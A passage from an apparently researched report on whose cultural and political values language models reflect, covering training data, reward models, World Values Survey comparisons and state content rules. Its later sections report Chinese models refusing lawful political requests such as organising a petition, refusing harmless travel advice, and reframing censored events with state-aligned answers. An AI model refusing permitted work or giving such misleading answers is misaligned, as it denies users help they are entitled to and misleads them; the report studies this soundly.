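| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Supervised fine-tuning, written by volunteers in many languages | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference training, with people from many countries | 50% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in the share of cultural content from pretraining onwards, but the share is higher in the preference dataset than in the fine-tuning dataset. The preference dataset is far smaller, though, with about 11,000 cultural items compared with 182,000. Mathematics accounts for much of the low share in the later stages, making up 42% of the labelled Dolci data and 89% of OpenThoughts.

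The fall from 65% partly results from the method. The researchers labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the prompts for later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. They also took equal samples from most languages, so the 65% doesn't describe a typical pretraining mixture, in which English dominates. The comparison among the later datasets is fairer, and it shows that the choice of prompts greatly affects how much cultural material a dataset contains. PRISM and Aya, whose prompts came from people in many countries, contain several times as much as the standard collections.

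The study of the Starling chatbot suggested that a reward model has little effect on subjects missing from the training prompts, so the model's earlier values on those subjects remain. A company could hire all its annotators locally, give them a standard set of coding and mathematics prompts, and leave the foreign model's advice about family almost unchanged.

When cultural questions do come up, the reward model may judge them badly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test built from 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and languages. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the culturally suitable response from four. Language models wrote the wrong responses using information that didn't match the culture. Guessing would score 25%, and the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%.

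Reward models did well on safety and worst on values, the subject a national developer would care about most. The value questions came from the World Values Survey. People in the same country disagree about values, so a test with one right answer suits values less well than proverbs, and some of the apparent mistakes may be defensible.

The researchers also altered the responses to see what affected the scores. The best reward models' scores changed a lot when a response got the central custom wrong and little when it was only reworded. Weaker models did the reverse, and their scores depended more on the language of the response or on whether it named the culture. A model trained on such scores could learn to add "in Chinese culture" without changing its advice. This weakness carries over into training. Among 17 reward models, those with higher CARB scores produced chat models that did better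 on separate cultural tests.

Fine-tuning a model for one group's tastes may make it a worse judge of other groups' tastes. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) examined the internal activity of small models as they read preferred and rejected responses. For standard preference datasets, the usual fine-tuning made the two kinds of response easier to tell apart. For PRISM's more diverse preferences, the two were distinct in the pretrained model, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the finished chat model. A foreign chat model used to label local preferences may therefore have lost the distinctions the developer needs.

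### Would enough local data solve the problem?

A defender of national data rules could reply that all these obstacles come from having too little local material, and there is good evidence for this. In the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, a second round of supervised fine-tuning replaced even extreme views. Varied candidate responses let models learn values that ordinary ones had obscured. Training also improves reward models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions rose from 71.4% to 84.3% after the researchers trained it to state cultural criteria before judging.

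A small number of local judgements may also be enough to label a much larger dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity for up to 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label about 50,000 more. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained on the 500 pairs alone. A small country could collect 500 careful judgements. But the training experiments used mainstream English-language datasets, so the method still needs to be tested on the preferences of a group that existing models serve badly.

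Local data helps less on subjects it doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues also tested their models on survey questions left out of the training data. The models still shifted towards the group that supplied more of the examples, but less strongly, and the shift levelled off once that group supplied about 70%. Going from 70% to 100% domestic data may therefore do little for subjects the data doesn't cover, and a law that sets only a percentage wouldn't require the data to cover them.

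Selecting the cultural part of a general dataset doesn't seem to be enough either. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 474,800 examples labelled as cultural. Its score on a test of social norms rose by only 0.2 percentage points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. They had more success when they kept all the data and labelled the examples by culture, place and subject. This raised the social norms score by 8 points compared with training on the same data without labels, though the score for knowledge of everyday culture fell by 1. They say nobody yet knows how much cultural data a model needs.

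So the reply is right about what is possible, but what local data contains and when developers use it matter more than how much there is. The most promising approach would combine example answers by local writers on questions where values matter, candidate responses that really differ, and a reward model tested on local judgements. None of the laws described earlier requires this combination, and a company could satisfy an origin rule without any of it.

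New values may also be less secure than the ones they replace. Liu and colleagues partly reversed the weight changes from the last stage of training. When that stage had reversed a model's earlier leaning, 48% to 59% of the answers that fitted its new views switched to the other party's, compared with at most 1% when both stages had pushed the same way. Prompts to take the other side seldom worked on the models whose leaning had been reversed, so ordinary users would be unlikely to bring the old values back. However, a developer who modified the model later might do so by accident.

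The methods that gave the most control over a model's views also exaggerated the majority's opinions more than most other methods did. A country that used them to remove foreign values could end up with a model that represents the views of the country's minorities even less.

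## Whose survey answers do models resemble, and can the comparison be trusted?

The finding that Indian models lean towards American opinion comes from survey questions, as does much of the evidence on models from other countries. Researchers give a chatbot multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) or a similar poll, then work out which country's respondents gave the most similar answers. The method is cheap and one set of questions covers dozens of countries, but researchers disagree about how much it reveals.

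### Turning answers into a distance

Suppose a question has four options running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one country, 10% of people choose the first option, 20% the second, 30% the third and 40% the fourth. Researchers ask a model the same question 100 times, and it picks the third option 20 times and the fourth 80 times. To match the country, 40 of those 100 answers would have to leave "strongly agree": 10 for the first option, 20 for the second and 10 for the third. Statisticians call this share the total variation distance. It equals half the sum of the differences between the percentages:

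½ × (10 + 20 + 10 + 40) = 40%

Total variation counts a move to the next option the same as a move across the whole scale. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer moves. Here 10 answers move three steps, 20 move two and 10 move one, for a total of 80 steps per 100 answers, or 0.8 per answer. Dividing by three, the longest possible move, gives 0.27 on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (everyone at opposite ends).

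| Model's answers across the four options | Answers that would have to move | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% / 20% / 80% | 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% / 20% / 30% / 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% / 0% | 70% | 0.27 |

The model in the middle row scores worse than the one above it because its 40 misplaced answers are at the wrong end of the scale. The model in the bottom row gives the same answer every time, yet its Wasserstein distance is as low as that of the model in the top row. A model that repeats one answer gets its lowest distance when that answer is the country's median. Chatbots often do repeat one answer, so they can score fairly well by repeating one near the median.

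Studies average such distances over many questions. Some read the probability that the model assigns to each option instead of asking repeatedly.

### The Western default in older models

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions that many later studies cite. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, supplied 2,203 of them and the WVS the other 353. The researchers tested one Anthropic model using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

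Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF used to train that model and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions it matched. The feedback may therefore not explain the result, even though most of it came from North Americans. This fits the evidence that whose opinions a model matches depends heavily on earlier stages of training.

The model's answers were also far less divided than people's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. About 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer. On this question the model was far from every country, including the one it resembled overall.

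*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) places five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart–Welzel map alongside 107 countries and territories. The models were asked to answer the map's ten survey questions as "an average human being". GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, and as a group they were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They agreed less on traditional versus secular values. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave secular answers, while GPT-4 was close to the world average.

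Both teams then named a country in the prompt. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of countries. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so the model resembled Finns much more when it wasn't asked to answer as one.

Such role play can replace a Western default with a caricature, as a Russian example from Durmus and colleagues shows. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% call it acceptable. By default, the model chose "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, that share rose to 73.9%, and "acceptable" fell to 0.5%.

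### What newer models do

The most detailed recent test, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 language-country pairs: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

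They compared four prompts. One asked the question in the local language. The others added that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the real answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative numbers mean the model moved further from the real answers.

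| Model | Typical starting distance | Local language only | User's country named | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

These distances are hard to interpret on their own. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one per model, question, setting and prompt, so each distance compares a single answer with a population's spread of answers. The distance can't reach zero unless everyone in the country agrees. In the invented country above, even the best single answer would score 0.27. The changes between prompts are therefore more informative than the starting distances.

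Writing in the local language made three of the four models slightly worse, so a user in Cairo who writes in Arabic shouldn't expect answers that reflect Egyptian values. Stating where the user comes from is probably the closest of these prompts to what a real product would do, but it helped only a little and didn't help Qwen at all.

Predictions worked better, especially for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. They helped least for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for those three were further from the truth than its default answers. This may be because the default is already roughly Anglophone, which leaves little room for improvement. Relative to the default, predictions were most accurate on religion. They were weak on trust and political institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and missed China's unusually high trust.

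Predicting a country's survey answers well shows what a model has learned about that country, but this may have no effect on the advice it gives. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a related finding by Meister and colleagues that models able to describe a group's range of opinions accurately often failed to reproduce it when answering as members of the group.

Other recent work finds much the same Western lean in models that anyone can download. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), naming a country in the prompt partly corrected this lean. Automatically optimised prompts improved the results further on average but still failed for some countries. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave five American-built models 234 occupations instead of nationalities. The models' answers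 were more secular when they played auditors and risk analysts, and more self-expressive when they played dancers and librarians, but almost all the occupations stayed in a broadly Western part of the map.

### Do models resemble the country that built them?

Chinese language models answer value surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people, and where a model was built makes only a small difference to its answers.

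The best evidence comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, with ten American ones. Each model answered two sets of questions 20 times. One set had 19 WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified, and the other was a 36-item questionnaire on moral priorities such as loyalty, fairness and purity. The paper compared the models' answers with those of individual Chinese and American respondents, about 5,000 people for the WVS and 1,000 for the other questionnaire. Its measure, cosine similarity, compares patterns of answers, such as which acts someone finds more justifiable than others, and ignores a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

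On both sets of questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents. On the WVS questions, the average gap in similarity was 0.30. It was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap slightly.

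On the moral questionnaire, even the average of the Chinese participants' own answers was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This weakens that half of the result, because some of the models' apparent American lean may come from the human data. But Haslett and colleagues found that the lean was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. The WVS data didn't have this problem, though that comparison excludes five models that refused to answer some of the questions.

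#### One question in three countries

Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik, but first compared it with an American and a Chinese model on the WVS question about the importance of God, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. They described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times as each kind of person. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the latest WVS wave doesn't cover. The table gives normalised Wasserstein distances, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

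| Model | United States | Slovakia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

No model did best on its own country, and Qwen did worst on China. About 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, but Qwen usually chose 7 or 8, even when prompted to answer as a Chinese person.

The table makes the comparison look clearer than it is. Chinese answers are easier to match because they cluster at one end of the scale. A model that always answered 1 would be about 0.20 from China, while a model that always answered 10, the most common American answer, would be about 0.37 from the United States. This may be why Bielik and Gemma look better on China than on the United States. The paper also describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone, but that can't be true of its Chinese characters,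 because constant sevens would put it at least 0.47 from China. Qwen had about a third as many parameters as the other two models, so its failure may have more to do with size than with origin. All the prompts named a country, so the test measures role play rather than the models' default answers. It adds little to the comparison of 20 models beyond a vivid example.

#### Other evidence on local models

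*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on customs, such as whether a host should open a gift at once, taken from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that describes 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, free-form answers from Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B all matched the customs of five English-speaking countries more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. In all three models, naming the United States changed internal activity just before the answer less than naming any other country did, which suggests that the United States may already be their default.

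Wedgwood and colleagues included three smaller regional models in their test. For Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the four global models' predictions moved 0.036 to 0.121 closer to the actual answers on average, while those of the Arabic model Jais moved 0.022 further away. YandexGPT-5-Lite improved by 0.010 on Russia, less than any global model. Airavata did better on India, improving by 0.031, about as much as Claude (0.032) but less than GPT-5.4 (0.093). These figures measure each model's improvement over its own default, so a regional model whose default was already closer to local answers would have less room to improve. Still, they give a developer in Cairo or Moscow little reason to expect a small local model to predict local opinion better than a large foreign one.

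#### A contrary result

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They took 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) to weigh the arguments and then agree or disagree. They sorted the statements by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The American and Chinese models differed from each other much as Americans and Chinese people do. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

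This comparison used only statements that the two groups of models had answered differently, which exaggerates the gap between them. The researchers also rescaled the results to match Hofstede's range of 0 to 100, so the sizes of the differences mean little. The direction of the differences is harder to dismiss, because if the scales were independent, it would match the human pattern on all six by chance once in 64 tries.

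The two findings are compatible. Chinese models can give slightly more Chinese answers than American models do while all of them remain much closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones, as the World Values Survey half of the 20-model comparison found. A researcher who looks only at where the models differ will see national differences but miss the default they mostly share, which matters more for a user in China.

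The reason this default appears in Chinese models is less certain. English web text and training on the outputs of American models are plausible causes, but none of these studies had access to the training data.

### Country compared with class, religion and education

The European study by Wightman and colleagues, which compared country with 15 social traits, is also relevant to whether "Western" is the right description. It tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Each model answered each of 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

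By country, Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about half a step on a question with six options. Models from French, Chinese and American developers ranked European countries similarly. Social traits produced smaller gaps. The largest was for religion, with Protestants matching 0.05 better than Muslims or Orthodox Christians. Richer and more educated people also matched better.

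The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted every national sample to have the same mix of social traits. Something about living in Sweden therefore brings its answers closer to the models', beyond its having more graduates, fewer religious people, and the other traits the survey records.

Country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, and country and social traits together accounted for 28% to 43%. These figures depend on what counts as a value. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions about personal priorities, such as how much someone cares about being rich or helping others. It mattered more on questions about public controversies, where a country's politics and media may shape the answers. A law meant to protect national values would have to specify whether it covers personal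 priorities, opinions on public controversies, or both.

### Does the wording produce the result?

All these comparisons assume that a model has something like stable opinions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) splits this into three assumptions and tests each: that a model's closeness to a culture doesn't depend on how researchers present the questions, that closeness on some issues predicts closeness on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. The paper concludes that survey-based methods have significant limitations and need routine robustness checks.

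Other studies have found that models' survey answers can be unstable. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Ceron and colleagues in which political answers changed when questions were rephrased or the options were reordered. In her thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) found that early Google models gave different answers depending on whether a question asked how "important" or how "unimportant" something was. Answers can also change when the same question is repeated with identical wording. In the European test, DeepSeek V4 departed from its own most common answer about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

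Johnson's World Values Benchmark addresses part of this problem by averaging results over several paraphrases of each question and correcting for a model's tendency to favour certain answer words regardless of the question. Tao and colleagues had already averaged over ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" or "world citizen", for all their models except GPT-3, and the lean towards self-expression values remained.

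Averaging across wordings removes the effects of any one wording but not a bias that they all share. All ten of those descriptions were in English and asked the model to speak for people in general. Wedgwood and colleagues compared prompts that asked the model to do different things, and the choice of prompt changed GPT-5.4's result from no improvement to the second-largest improvement in the study. A result from a single prompt therefore reflects that prompt as well as the model.

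The assumption about extrapolation is riskier for small tests. Ten questions define the whole cultural map, and the comparison of models from three countries uses only one question. In an example from Johnson, the early Google model PaLM was tested on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, and its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. Someone who had tested only that question would have reported that the model defaults to Eastern values.

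The objections weaken precise figures more than the general finding. A Western lean has appeared across different surveys, distance measures, prompts and developers, and random noise wouldn't consistently produce the same lean. But different wording could easily reverse a finding that a model is 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, or that one version is closer to India than the last.

### Do survey answers predict ordinary advice?

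People rarely ask chatbots survey questions, such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Tao and colleagues warned that although people's survey answers correlate with their behavior, models' answers may not.

Arif and colleagues presented models with 9,261 situations in two formats, one asking the model to choose between two courses of action and the other asking for free-form advice. When the prompt named the country, the models chose the locally customary option 76–87% of the time, but their advice fitted the custom only 58–75% of the time. When it didn't, the figures were 70–78% and 40–52% respectively. Guessing would get half the two-option questions right, which accounts for some of the difference, but a model can still recognise the local custom without recommending it in its advice.

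The same experiment suggests that a prompt can easily override what a model has learned. When the prompt named a country and stated a false custom for it, only 16% to 43% of free-form answers fit the true custom, and on two-option questions the models did worse than guessing.

Multiple-choice tests therefore seem to show the direction of a model's default correctly but overstate how well it adapts. The earlier comparison of 21 models on everyday requests, which used no survey questions, found the same lean towards secular and self-expression values. But knowing a custom, such as that Thai colleagues avoid direct criticism, doesn't settle a question of values, such as whether someone should move abroad or care for a parent. No study has yet tested the same models on both a value survey and long conversations about such choices.

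### What an average hides

A country's average answer can hide a deep division, so a model can match the average while representing almost nobody. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales, far from the real national scores. The study therefore proposed a measure that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average. Answers near the middle can still score well in other studies. In the European study, the two models with the highest overall match, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were the two that tended to choose the middle of the scale.

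Fine-tuning on survey data can make this worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Russia and China. They then asked each model to answer as 80 real respondents per country. They scored the models on alignment, which was how closely the answers matched the real respondent's, and on diversity, which was how much the answers differed between respondents from different countries.

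Alignment rose for all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the diversity of their answers fell sharply. Real respondents scored 37.9 on diversity, the untrained models between 17.5 and 31.2, and every trained model below 11. People used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used between one and two. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time.

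This happens because a score based on average closeness rewards a model for giving everyone the same safe answer (see the bottom row of the first table), and training teaches the model to do that. The model then matches people with unusual views less well. For one Nigerian profile, a Qwen model's match fell from 52 to 38 after training meant to improve it. The experiment covered only supervised fine-tuning, and each model learned from many countries at once, so separate national models might keep more variety. But a regulator that certified models by their average distance from a national survey would reward the same behaviour.

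#### Measuring agreement within a country

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, was designed for groups whose members partly disagree. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to 12 subject areas of the WVS in ten countries. The method works in three steps:

1. Calculate how closely each pair of respondents agree across all the questions in an area.
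2. Find the single pattern of answers that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. The share it accounts for shows how far the group holds one common view.
3. Estimate the group's consensus answer to each question, giving more weight to respondents who fit the pattern well.

The researchers did this once for a country's people and once for ten models, each answering for that country under six different prompts. They could then check whether the two groups' answers showed the same consensus and whether that consensus was equally strong.

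On religion, the consensus among the models' answers matched the human consensus on every question in the five more ethnically diverse countries and on 80% of questions in the five less diverse ones. But the models' answers agreed with one another more than people's did, and a common pattern explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation. On economic values, the models' answers also agreed more than people's, but their consensus matched the human one on only about 30% of questions. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models' answers agreed much less than people's.

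An ordinary distance score would not distinguish these cases, even though a model that is right about the majority but misses dissent needs different training from one that is confidently wrong. One weakness of the method is that ten models are not a population. Five came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so some of their agreement may reflect shared training. The method also measures agreement between models, so it can't show whether any single model would reproduce a country's range of views.

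### An ageing survey that models may have read

The latest WVS wave ran from 2017 to 2022, partly during the pandemic. Deep religious differences between Jordan and Sweden probably remain, but opinions on science, governments or migration can change in a few years. On those topics, a model could match the survey perfectly and still be out of date, or differ from it because it reflects more recent opinions.

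Wightman and colleagues also warn that models have probably been trained on the WVS's questions, its results and papers that use it to test models, since the survey has been public for decades. A model asked to predict what Jordanians think might be reproducing a published table. This matters most for predictions and role play, because memorized results would raise the score. It matters less for default answers, because no country's results are the obvious ones to reproduce.

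Using the newer European Social Survey solves most of the problem of outdated answers and makes it less likely that models have memorised the results. But it covers only Europe and Israel, so it can't replace the World Values Survey for China, India or most of the countries that models seem to match worst.

Even new survey data wouldn't settle whether a question means the same thing in every country. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Alemán and Woods, which found that the WVS value scales, at least in their usual form, don't support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Part of the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan may therefore come from differences in how Jordanians and Finns understand the questions. The comparison is less reliable for the countries that models resemble least than for the rich democracies they already resemble.

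## Do state rules on content show in what models say?

Chinese and American models give similar answers on moral questions such as divorce and euthanasia. They differ much more on subjects where Chinese law sets specific requirements, such as protest, separatism and the image of the state. Chinese models refuse to answer more of these questions and repeat the government's position more often. The law is an obvious explanation, but a model can also learn a government's views from news text, and some American models seem to have done so.

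### The same questions to Chinese and American models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked most models each question 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English.

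In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

The results on false statements were less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That could be deliberate suppression or an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about him.

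Thirty of the questions covered subjects that people in China can look up freely. The Chinese models refused these much less often, which suggests they aren't simply weaker or more cautious about everything. But the restrictions can block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were still fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives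 in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one dataset.

CAISI isn't neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to look for malign foreign influence in rival countries' models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its measure also covers only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it can't show how often the models repeat American ones.

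### Changing only the country in the request

Comparisons between countries can depend heavily on which models researchers choose. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. They compared harmful political requests, such as requests for help manipulating an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

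Their second test gives stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. Only the names of the cities and the government changed. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
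|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models (Llama and Qwen) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The American models also refused more requests about China, possibly because organising a petition there is riskier for the user. The same caution could explain part of the Chinese models' gap, but that gap is 62 points, compared with 23 for the American models.

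Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often (60%) than requests that only expressed a view (33%). Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests for mobilisation and 24% of those for opinions. American models showed the same tendency, about half as strongly. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that criticise officials.

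### When refusals give way to approved answers

A model can refuse less often without becoming more open. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept images and have downloadable weights. They showed the models 200 images related to Chinese politics, such as the 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square, and also asked about some of the subjects by name. A judge model recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned" answers, which advance the Chinese government's account. One such answer described the tanks as a military parade.

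Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while state-aligned answers rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. Users know to look elsewhere when a model refuses, but they may believe a fluent state-aligned answer.

The four versions differ in size and design, so the trend may not be a response to regulation. But China's safety standard gives companies a reason to make this change, because a model that refuses every sensitive question fails the standard's test.

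State-aligned answers are harder to count than refusals. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly on refusals but much less on which answers were state-aligned. By one judge model's count, the seven Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 3.2 times as often as Llama and France's Pixtral, but by another's the ratio was only 1.6.

### American, European and Russian models

Refusing to discuss politicians from one's own country isn't unique to Chinese models. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, examined 14 model versions from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but they were unevenly spread:

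- Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia.
- DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others.
- Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other rich countries.
- Mistral, from France, came second among the Western models.

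These refusals may have different causes. A company may avoid questions about politicians for fear of errors or accusations of bias, even if no law requires it to. Some refusals may also be harmless, because the count included answers stating that the model had no information about the person.

Models from the same country can also differ. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared the moral judgements in models' descriptions of political figures. The judgements differed between regions. They also differed among American models on progressive values, and between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international users.

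#### The American order on "woke" AI

The American government uses its purchasing rules to put pressure on what models say. Its order of July 2025 was published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. The order leaves the details to guidance from the Office of Management and Budget and allows exceptions for national security systems.

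The order gives examples of model behavior the White House objects to. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images of people of other races. Another said that users shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The White House also said it was reluctant to control how models sold to private customers behave.

The American order puts less pressure on companies than China's rules do. A Chinese company needs official clearance to offer the public a chatbot that could shape opinion, while an American company that ignores the order risks only its federal sales. But a company that doesn't want to maintain a separate federal version might change the model it sells to everyone. Researchers could measure the order's effect by comparing federal and public versions of a model, or versions from before and after July 2025.

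### Filters, fine-tuning or pretraining text?

Political differences between models can come from pretraining text, from fine-tuning and annotation, or from a filter the company runs alongside the model. Four comparisons help separate these causes, but each leaves something unresolved.

| Comparison | What it separates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model through its service and from downloaded weights | Filters in the service from what the model has learned | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
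| A base model and the finished chat model | Pretraining from fine-tuning | Annotators' preferences, example answers and written company policy |
| The same question in two languages | Influences specific to one language from those that apply in every language | Pretraining text, fine-tuning and filters, which can all vary by language |
| Models from before and after a rule | Changes that follow the rule from older differences | Anything else the company changed in the meantime |

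#### The deployed service and the downloadable weights

Some restrictions clearly operate outside the model. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's service sometimes suggests a new topic and then erases the previous conversation. Qwen's service can return an error when a request fails a content inspection. Liu and colleagues counted such errors as refusals, so the rates for Chinese models in their table may include both requests blocked by filters and refusals the models wrote.

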